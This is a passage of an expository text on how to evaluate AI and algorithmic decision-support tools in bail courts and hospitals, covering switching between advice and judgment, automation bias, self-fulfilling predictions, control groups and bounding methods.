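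The effect at a threshold can differ greatly from the effect of having a tool, as it did in Virginia. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies there, a low enough risk score led to a recommendation against jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants who just qualified for this recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. Their sentences were also about 23% shorter, so the judges were clearly paying attention to the tool.

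The researchers then compared defendants who were eligible for the tool with defendants who weren't, before and after its introduction. Among nonviolent offenders, the tool had no net effect on the share locked up or the length of sentences, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Both results can be true. Suppose that without the tool, judges would have locked up 53% of defendants on each side of the threshold. With it, they lock up 50% of those just below and 56% of those just above. That is a six-point gap, but if the two groups are the same size, the total hasn't changed. An evaluator who used only the threshold design could easily have reported that the tool kept people out of prison. In the 2024 journal version, Stevenson and Doleac likewise report no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety.

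### Matching on recorded traits

When a tool is available to everyone but not everyone uses it, an evaluator can match each case in which someone used the tool with a similar case in which nobody did. Like filling in outcomes for jailed defendants, this assumes that the records contain every difference that matters. If they do, the subtraction that recovered the change in false positives in Dane County works here too.

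The assumption often fails because people consult a tool when they are worried. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, and doctors open the tool for 100 of them. Sixty of those patients look unwell in a way that nobody writes down, compared with 20 of the others. Suppose also that the tool has no effect, and that 30% of the patients who look unwell die, compared with 10% of the rest. There will be 22 deaths among patients whose doctors used the tool and 14 among the others, so the tool will seem to have caused eight deaths.

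Evaluators can check the matching by comparing the two groups on something the tool could not have affected, such as how ill the patients were the day before. A difference suggests that the matching has failed. Random assignment sometimes allows a better comparison, for instance when cases go to a lenient or a strict judge by chance. If staff use the tool in every case, there are no current cases to match, so evaluators have to use cases from earlier years or other sites.

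### Imitating a planned trial

In target trial emulation, the evaluator writes the protocol of the trial they would have liked to run, then follows it as closely as possible using existing records. The protocol states who is eligible, which strategies are being compared, when follow-up starts, which outcomes count and how the analysis will work. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, recommends the method for AI tools and says the protocol should define both the model and the action its alerts are meant to trigger.

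For a hospital alert, the imaginary trial might enrol each patient when their score first crosses the threshold, show the alert for half of them and count deaths over the next 30 days. If the hospital kept the data used to calculate the score, the evaluator can work out when patients in earlier years would have crossed the threshold and use them as the group without the alert. This comparison still has the weaknesses of any before-and-after study.

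Fixing the start of follow-up prevents a common error. Suppose 200 patients trigger an alert and 20 die within six hours, before a specialist team can reach anyone. The team then sees half of the 180 survivors. Its visits have no effect, and 10% of each half die later.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the team | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Not seen by the team | 110 | 29 | 26% |

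The team appears to save many lives, but only because a patient had to survive six hours to be seen. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. If the evaluator starts counting at six hours for everyone still alive, the death rate is 10% in both groups. A careful protocol makes such mistakes easy to spot, but it can't adjust for a trait that nobody recorded, so the emulation still depends on the same assumption as matching.

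### Agreement with real trials

Researchers can test target trial emulation by emulating a trial that has already been run and comparing the results. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations. In 79% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance could explain. The correlation between the emulated and real effects was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. In the 62 pairs where the emulation followed the trial's design most closely, agreement rose to 87% and the correlation to 0.83. That leaves 30 of the other 44 pairs in agreement, or 68%.

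These figures may somewhat overstate the agreement. Two noisy estimates can be far apart and still count as agreeing. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol, and researchers who already know a trial's result may unintentionally choose an analysis that reproduces it.

The figures are also mostly about drugs, which account for 99 of the 106 pairs, while only two pairs concerned medical devices. Wang and colleagues left out behavioural, policy and educational interventions because these depend so much on their setting. Decision-support tools do too. An earlier analysis of 29 pairs found that treatment starting in hospital helped explain disagreement, because insurance claims don't record it. That would be a problem for most hospital alerts, although an evaluator with the hospital's own records could avoid it.

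The Public Safety Assessment allows one rough comparison between a trial and a study without one. In the first year of the Dane County trial, the advice did not change how many people got signature bonds. The overall fall in money bail in Mecklenburg County would suggest a much larger effect. The small fall in money bail in that county's domestic violence cases is much closer to the trial's result, although the two counties have different judges and rules for turning scores into recommendations.

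## What people do with the advice

In Dane County and Mecklenburg County, judges who read a risk score seem mostly to have decided as they would have without it. A tool can improve or worsen outcomes only where someone switches, meaning that the advice leads them to a different decision. Some switches correct a mistake and others spoil a good decision, so

effect of the advice = (right switches × average gain) − (wrong switches × average loss)

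This is the earlier formula for the average effect, with the cases sorted by whether the change helped.

### Counting the switches

Suppose a doctor has to say whether each of 1,000 patients has a disease. The doctor alone gets 800 right, and a tool gets 900 right.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 740 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 160 | 40 |

The advice can make a difference only for the 220 patients on whom the doctor and the tool disagree. Switching to the tool's answer would be right for 160 of them and wrong for 60, so the result depends on which patients the doctor switches for.

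| What the doctor does when the tool disagrees | Right switches | Wrong switches | Patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Always follows it | 160 | 60 | 900 |
| Follows 90% of the good advice and 20% of the bad | 144 | 12 | 932 |
| Follows 30% of the good advice and 80% of the bad | 48 | 48 | 800 |
| Follows 20% of the good advice and 80% of the bad | 32 | 48 | 784 |

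The tool is equally accurate in every row. A doctor could easily produce the seemingly perverse results in the last two rows by sticking to firm but mistaken impressions and deferring to the tool whenever the case is unclear and the tool's advice sounds confident.

The two kinds of switch may also differ in value. If a wrong switch does three times as much harm as a right switch does good, a doctor who always follows the tool does 160 units of good and 180 of harm. Patients would be worse off overall, even though more of them get a correct diagnosis.

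When people change their decisions after getting advice, they can introduce almost as many errors as they correct. The health workers in Kano changed their prescriptions in more than half of visits, yet the physicians on site found almost as many errors afterwards as before.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients from Stanford. Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions, with or without an AI model's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared their answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The chest X-rays that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed appear to come from this experiment.

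The model's AUROC was 0.85, better than that of 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to its predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, which the model was not given, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others offset each other in the average. Seeing the model's prediction helped radiologists when it gave a condition a very low probability, but made them do worse when the probability was somewhere in the middle. The extra information could not have hurt them if they had combined it correctly with their own judgment, so they must have been combining the two badly.

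Agarwal and colleagues describe how with an equation. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and the best-fitting version is

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × AI evidence + 0.88 × log-odds without AI

Here the AI evidence is how far the model's prediction, in log-odds, lies from the usual rate of the condition. The low weight of 0.26 means that radiologists gave the model too little influence relative to their own view. On its own this mistake would be harmless, since their estimates would move in the right direction but not far enough. The damage comes from radiologists treating the model's prediction as independent of their own view, although both were based on the same X-ray.

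Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on one patient's scan and puts the chance of the condition at 30%. The model also gives 30%, based on the same shadow, so the radiologist's estimate should not change. Someone who treated the model's 30% as fresh evidence, at full weight, would go up to 62%. With the weights in the equation, the radiologist ends at about 40%. The typical participant considered a missed diagnosis twice as bad as a false alarm, which means ordering follow-up whenever the chance exceeds one in three. By that standard, the radiologist would order follow-up after seeing the model's estimate but not before, even though the model added no information.

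The researchers also sorted the readings by what the model added to the radiologist's own information. In a quarter of them, the model's prediction, taken at face value, pointed in the right direction without overstating the evidence, and the average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the rest, the prediction overstated the evidence or pointed in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.03 to 0.04. Across all the readings, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel out. This sorting may somewhat exaggerate the contrast because it relies on each radiologist's unaided reading, and a second look at an X-ray tends to be less extreme than an extreme first one even without AI. Sorting by the model's confidence avoids that problem.

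Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most patients should be assessed either by the model alone or by a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Their study doesn't establish this for radiology in general. The participants saw 50 practice examples and got no feedback, and the model dated from 2019 and gave only a probability. Radiologists who use one product for years might learn when it adds useful information.

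### Judges who overrule the algorithm

People who depart from a tool's advice often say they have information the tool lacks. Angelova and colleagues measured the value of that information using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

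A judge may override the tool because they want to jail fewer people than its designers did, or because they disagree about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 83 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or faced a new arrest. At a fixed release rate, each person the judge releases against the algorithm's ranking takes the place of someone the judge jails against it, so the swap helps only if the person released is the safer of the two.

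Some of those 83 would be people the judge had jailed. To estimate their missing outcomes, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated to a supremely lenient judge, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did, but separately for each cutoff on the risk score.

They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Some 69% of the judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random. That last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 41% to 97%. Even so, 15.9% of the people the judges released went on to misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants. The judges' selection was worse than no selection. (Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents in total, about 15 per 100 defendants instead of 13.)

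How far to trust this result depends on the extrapolation. If the researchers had assumed nothing about the jailed defendants and ignored the random assignment of judges, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the rest, the share was at least 87%. The results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests taken separately, so the judges were probably not trading one kind of misconduct for another.

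The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had similar experience and politics to their colleagues, and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked much the same on paper. Former law enforcement officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but no other background trait clearly mattered. The better judges differed in how they used information outside the algorithm. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded data alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they noticed was helping them, while the other judges did worse than the model of theirs.

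The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from pretrial staff. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been rearrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk people, but misconduct did not detectably fall. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while the better judges named mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

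Judges' performance persisted, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of a judge's cases. But the estimates for most individual judges are too noisy to rank them reliably, so a court that let only the better judges override the tool would misclassify some.

These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the tool would have done worse than the judge. But the evaluators there used the tool's own cutoffs, which would have required cash bail more often than the judge did. A tool can rank people well and still have a badly chosen cutoff. The 90% figure compares judges who saw the advice with the algorithm alone. It doesn't measure how those judges would have done without the advice, so it doesn't show that the advice was useless.

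Research on hiring allows both comparisons. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a job test that 15 firms introduced for low-skilled service workers. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that the test, which was introduced at 131 locations at different times, lengthened the average time that new workers stayed by about 15%. Managers who more often appeared to overrule the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires from similar pools of applicants. The firms gained from the test and would probably have gained more if managers had overruled it less. However, a manager in an unpopular location might both make more exceptions and lose workers faster, and managers might want more from a new hire than a long stay.

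### Reasons for following that have nothing to do with accuracy

A judge who releases someone against a tool's advice may have to answer for it later. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. This is consistent with the recommendation making leniency less risky for the judge, who can point to it if something goes wrong.

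Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, yet an evaluator who counted agreement with the tool as success would have recorded an improvement.

### Doctors shown planted errors

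Following a tool's wrong advice is known as automation bias. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2026, that measured this bias among 44 physicians in Pakistan. They had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

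About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given sound suggestions listed the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given some flawed suggestions. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%.

Beger, in *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, concludes from this that training is necessary but insufficient. It's fair to call the training insufficient, but everyone in the trial had it, so the trial can't show how much it helped, if at all.

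We can estimate the harm from bad advice with the switching formula. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, correct diagnoses in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points. A real tool that gave comparably bad advice to one patient in 20 would therefore lead to about 1.4 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients, which it could easily make up with good advice to the others. This estimate may overstate the harm, because the comparison group saw correct suggestions, so the 29 points include the loss of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. Separating the two would require a group that saw no suggestions.

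An earlier vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues did measure clinicians' accuracy without the model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy fell to 61.7% when clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When they also saw explanations of those predictions, accuracy was only 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Changing how the advice is displayed may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians saw suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored significantly higher. But the traffic light is in effect a second opinion, and it can help only when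 the other models don't make the same mistake. They may be more likely to catch errors that researchers planted than errors that language models tend to share.

### A tool that doctors stopped opening

Advice can't change a decision if nobody looks at it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. For four weeks, one unit had the system and a parallel unit worked as usual, with 1,138 patients between them. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes quicker with the system, a difference that could be due to chance.

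Over the study, use fell from 68% to 30%. Each additional hour on shift also lowered a physician's odds of opening the system by 28%. A physician with a 60% chance of opening it in the first hour would have a chance of about 29% four hours later and 10% eight hours later.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible for the decline within a shift, although the patients and the workload may also change as the hours pass. Fatigue alone can't explain the decline over four weeks, since every week has early and late hours. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or physicians decided the system wasn't worth the time.

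Less use may not reduce the benefit proportionately. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so physicians may have reserved the system for cases where they found it most helpful. To learn what the hospital gets for its money, an evaluator should still compare all patients in each unit, including those whose physician never opened the system.

### Recording the decision on both sides of the advice

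Most organisations record the advice and the final decision, which lets them calculate only how often the two agree. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive flags at first and 12% by the second year, and patient mortality did not change. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive flags and others almost none.

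The fall in rejections from 30% to 12% could be good or bad, depending on which flags radiologists reject. Suppose that 10 of every 100 flags are false. If radiologists reject 12 flags, including nine of the false ones, they have learned when to trust the tool. If their 12 rejections include only two false flags, they have largely stopped catching its errors, even though their agreement rate is the same.

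For each case, an evaluator can record the person's decision before seeing the advice, the advice itself, and the decision afterwards. With a reliable check on who was right, the evaluator can then count how often people switched to a correct answer, switched to a wrong one, or missed a chance to correct a mistake by following the advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) uses data of this kind from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision.

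Asking people for a decision before they see the advice takes time, and they may defend that first answer or give it little thought because they know help is coming. They may also change their minds just from looking twice. Agarwal and colleagues faced this problem in the part of their experiment where radiologists read each case first without AI and then with it. A hospital could limit the burden by asking for first decisions in a random sample of cases, and could withhold the advice in some of those to see how often a second look alone changes the answer. In bail, the log shows when judges changed their decisions but often not whether they were right to, because no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A court therefore still needs a trial of the tool or one of the methods for selective labels.

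The log should also record how the advice appeared on the screen, whether the user opened it, what training the user had, and how busy the shift was. Each of these could change the number of right and wrong switches even if the model stays the same, so results from a hospital's test with well-rested volunteers may not hold for an overstretched night shift.

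## Measuring a tool after it has begun to change outcomes

When staff act on a tool's advice, they change the outcomes that evaluators later use to check the tool. Suppose a hospital tests an alert on old records. The alert flags 100 patients who had no treatment, 40 of whom died. Once the hospital switches it on, the alert flags another 100 patients just like the first. Staff treat them all, and the treatment halves their risk of death, so 20 die. The share of alerts that correctly predict death has fallen from 40% to 20% because the alerts led to treatment that saved lives.

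A hospital that tracks only accuracy might withdraw an alert that prevents 20 deaths for every 100 patients it flags. It would see the same figures if the treatment did nothing and the alert had started flagging healthier patients, 20 in every 100 of whom were going to die anyway. To tell the two situations apart, the hospital needs to know how many flagged patients would have died without the alert, but its records no longer contain that number once staff treat all of them.

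### Harmful predictions that come true

The reverse can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner, so the model is accurate. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited and goes on treating those who don't.

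An example with invented numbers shows what happens to the accuracy figures. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 of whom survive six months whether or not they get radiotherapy, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 of whom survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. For the hospital alert, suppose there are also 900 patients it doesn't flag, 45 of whom die.

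| | Deaths before | Deaths after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital alert, 1,000 patients | 85 | 65 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Radiotherapy model, 200 patients | 100 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUROC falls for the alert, which saves 20 lives, and rises for the radiotherapy model, which causes 20 extra deaths. It rises because the patients with the worst predictions now die even more often. Doctors do use predictions this way, for example when they use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid treatment they expect to be futile. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose even when treatment effects were not extreme.

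To interpret a change in AUROC, an evaluator needs to know who got the treatment before the model arrived and who gets it now.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients predicted to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients predicted to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients predicted to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
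| Patients predicted to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies only to a simplified setting in which the model divides patients into two groups and nothing else changes. In a real hospital, AUROC might also fall because the model is poorly suited to the new patients. The researchers suggest that a beneficial effect could explain low figures such as those for Epic's first sepsis model, but this explanation fits that case poorly because the Michigan study excluded hospital stays in which the alert could have fired.

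Calibration can mislead an evaluator too. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. In the same simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. A hospital that requires a risk score to stay calibrated would therefore reject any score that changed outcomes.

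A developer can avoid part of this problem by predicting the risk under each treatment option, such as a 40% risk of death without treatment and a 20% risk with it. Both numbers can stay correct however doctors respond to them. But estimating them is as hard as estimating the benefit of treatment.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so invalidate it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two modern examples. A website that predicts you will like a video displays it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. A traffic app that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for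 the model with the smallest error on a fixed source of data. The theory of performative prediction, which dates from 2020, lets the data depend on the model in use. A model's error after launch can then be small because the model fits existing patterns well, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or because its use pushes people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. They call the second effect steering, and it was the only reason the radiotherapy model became more accurate.

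Developers usually respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent data, which can make matters worse. Suppose the hospital's alert fires when the predicted risk is at least 30%. After a year of successful treatment, the records show that 20% of the patients it flags die. The retrained model therefore predicts a risk of 20% for such patients, so no alert fires, they go untreated, and 40% of them die. The next retraining puts the predicted risk back at 40%, and the death rate continues to alternate between 20% and 40%. No score for these patients can be accurate, because any score of 30% or more leads to a death rate of 20% and any lower score leads to 40%.

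If doctors respond more gradually, retraining may settle on a score that matches the outcomes, but that isn't necessarily good for patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers patients whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose doctors treat half of these patients when the score is 30%. Then 30% of them have the bad outcome, and the score looks perfect even though half of them went without a treatment that works. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict the model. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, on a suitable definition of accuracy, but that the predictions are often undesirable.

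One tool can also spoil the data used to train another. OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions at two US health systems. The simulation covered retraining a model after use, building a new model where another had already been used, and running two models at once. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, the researchers concluded that data from patients whose care a model has influenced may be unsuitable for training further models. For instance, if a sepsis alert saves lives, a later model that predicts death may learn that the signs of sepsis are not very dangerous.

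### Short trials of a moving target

Once a tool is in use, developers update the software, and users learn when to trust it or stop looking at it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that these changes can interact in ways that standard monitoring methods don't allow for. A three-year trial averages over several versions of the tool and several stages of its users' experience, so its result may not describe any combination of version and experience that still exists.

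This is an argument for short randomised deployments. After each major update, the hospital would give the new version to randomly chosen wards for a few weeks and use the other wards as controls. It would then have a result before either the software or the staff had changed much.

A four-week trial may be long enough to measure how quickly patients get antibiotics, but it is rarely long enough to measure deaths. People may also use the tool differently after the first weeks, as happened when emergency physicians gradually stopped opening SHAKED and Kentucky judges returned to their old habits. The hospital would still need to keep a control group for longer to see whether the effect lasts.

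### Ways to keep a baseline

Hospitals have four main ways to keep track of what would happen without a tool, and they measure different things.

| Method | Does the model still predict well? | Does the tool still improve outcomes? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing control group | Yes | Yes, if the group is large enough | Some people go without the advice |
| Silent running | Yes, if no other version is affecting care | No | Delay before anyone can benefit |
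| Periodic replay | Not by itself | Shows only whether decisions improve | Experts' time |
| Causal adjustment | Yes, if its assumptions hold | No | Statistical work, and assumptions that may be impossible to check |

The most direct method is to keep withholding the score for a small random group of patients. Doctors can still offer them all the usual treatments, so these patients' outcomes show the risk under ordinary care. A developer can retrain the model on this group, and an evaluator can compare its outcomes with everyone else's. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't substitute for this group, because doctors are more likely to leave people untreated when the score is low.

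Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated how large the control group, which goes without the score, should be for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If the group is too small, the next version of the model will predict poorly for everyone, and if it is too large, too many women will go without the score. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300, or 2.6%. Based on the paper's figures, a control group of that size would have roughly 15 to 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia, compared with about 8,200 cases in the whole population.

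A group of that size is suitable for retraining but gives only a weak test of whether the score helps. The expected difference in pre-eclampsia rates is about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.15. A hospital would need a larger group or more years of data to measure the benefit.

The ethical objection to such a group is stronger than to a first trial, because the hospital now has reason to believe the tool works. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes a conflict between the interests of the individual patient and those of the population. A doctor who has an accurate score should consider it, but if every doctor does so, the next version of the model will be less accurate for everyone.

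Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose a control group that goes without the tool's score. Selecting patients at random gives the most representative data but normally means not asking for their consent. Selecting whole hospitals lets each doctor treat all patients alike but makes care depend on where a patient lives. Asking for volunteers gives patients a choice, but volunteers tend to differ from other people, so the next model may work badly for groups that rarely volunteer. The researchers think that even consent may not justify withholding a score if going without it could cause serious harm, which makes a continuing control group hardest to defend for the tools that help most.

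If a hospital can't justify a control group, an evaluator may still be able to use a regression discontinuity design. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* adapts this design to models that keep learning, where one patient's outcome can affect later patients' scores.

In a silent trial, a hospital connects the model to its live systems without letting the output affect care. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals make too little use of such trials, which can test accuracy, fairness and possible thresholds on local patients. But a silent trial can't show how staff would respond to the advice, and its results are harder to interpret when the model is an update. If the old version is still sending alerts, the new one may seem to raise false alarms about patients whom the old alerts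 are saving. Nobody acts on the silent model's warnings, even when they are correct and a patient is in danger. That is easier to defend at the start, when nobody knows whether the warnings are reliable, than after months of good results.

Khosravi and Huo propose replays in which experts redo finished cases without the tool. This puts no patient at risk, and the main ethical concern is that more people read patients' records. But the longer staff have worked with a tool, the less their unaided decisions resemble those of staff who never had it. A hospital could save a set of cases that staff decided before the tool arrived, but those cases will become less relevant as treatments change.

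The fourth method is to correct the accuracy figures statistically. Suppose staff treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients, and eight of the 20 untreated patients die. If chance decided who went untreated, the method correctly estimates that 40 of the 100 would have died without treatment. But if staff left those 20 untreated because they looked well, perhaps only four of them die, and the estimate falls to 20, which is too low.

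Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, applied such corrections to a simulated model that predicts hospital readmission within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high score by scheduling a follow-up appointment. The monitoring methods add up evidence of poor predictions and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. Uncorrected monitoring raised the alarm fastest when risk rose across the whole patient population, but could be among the slowest when risk rose only in a subgroup. The most sensitive of the corrected methods looked for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme, instead of tracking the share of predictions that came true.

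Several of these methods need some flagged patients to go untreated, but few do when doctors closely follow an accurate model. A hospital could randomise the treatment itself, but that is much harder to justify than withholding a score, and in the simulations it sped up detection only in some cases. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* shows that valid monitoring is possible even when doctors have unrecorded reasons for treating a patient, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. That assumption may fail if doctors come to trust the model more. The method withholds nothing from patients, but a wrong assumption could harm them by leading the hospital to keep a failing model.

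### Using an old trial to judge a new model

Few hospitals will run a new trial for every model update. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how an evaluator can use the results of an old trial to assess a new model. Suppose a trial randomly assigned some hospitals to an alert and others to no alert. The evaluator runs the new model on the trial's patients and looks for a trial group in which similar patients had the same output as the new model gives. Chen and Oberst assume that staff who get no alert behave as they would without the tool. They also assume that an alert from a better-performing model leads to an outcome at least as good as the same alert from a worse one, because staff are more likely to trust the better model.

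If the new model flags patients for whom no alert fired in the trial, the evaluator has no evidence of how those patients would fare with an alert, and can only put bounds on the result. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) narrows these bounds by using the correct diagnosis for each patient. It assumes that correct advice never leads to a worse outcome than incorrect advice.

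In the invented example below, the two models perform equally well overall, so staff trust them equally.

| Patients | Number | Survivors with the old model | Survivors with the new model, Chen and Oberst | Survivors with the new model, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both models | 150 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Flagged only by the old model | 50 | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged only by the new model, correctly | 30 | 24 | 0–30 | 24–30 |
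| Flagged only by the new model, wrongly | 20 | 19 | 0–20 | 0–19 |
| Flagged by neither | 750 | 735 | 735 | 735 |
| Total | 1,000 | 955 | 910–960 | 934–959 |

Among the 30 patients whom only the new model correctly flags, 24 survive without an alert, so at least 24 should survive with one. A false alarm can't lead to a better result than correctly leaving a patient alone, so at most 19 of the other 20 survive. The new model could still be slightly better than the old one or considerably worse. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that false alarms kill all 20 of those patients. If the hospital assumes that false alarms would cause at most one extra death among them, the range narrows to 952–959.

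Zhang and colleagues also revise the assumption about trust. They accept that staff benefit from trusting a better model when its advice is correct, but more trust also makes the same mistake more harmful when the advice is wrong. They let trust vary between types of patient because users may learn which types a model performs well on.

Zhang and colleagues' first assumption, that correct advice is no more harmful than incorrect advice, fails if staff do the opposite of what the tool recommends. It also fails if a correct diagnosis leads to harmful treatment, as when screening finds a cancer that would never have caused trouble. The assumption about trust fails if staff's trust in a model doesn't match its performance. For example, they might distrust a better model because of one memorable mistake, or follow a worse one because its advice sounds more confident.

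A trial of several models can expose some of these failures. For instance, if two models give the same correct advice about similar patients, but the patients do worse with the better-performing model, the assumption about trust is wrong. Passing such a test doesn't prove an assumption. Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models in one trial, partly to make these checks possible. Such a trial also tests more kinds of alert.

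Zhang and colleagues' method works best when the correct answer is available for everyone and the prediction can't influence it. A later test can show whether a patient had pneumonia, whatever the model predicted. But if a model predicts death within 90 days, treatment may change the outcome. And if it predicts missed court dates, the court can't observe whether people in jail would have missed theirs.

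The researchers tried their method on simulated outcomes based on Dane County's bail records. They scored results from 0 to 1, rewarding court appearances and penalising demands for bail. For a new risk score, their method gave a range of 0.62 to 0.74, which contained the true value of 0.73. Chen and Oberst's method gave a range three times as wide. But even the narrower range spans 0.12, which is wide when many of the trials discussed so far found effects of a few percentage points at most.

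### When higher accuracy is enough

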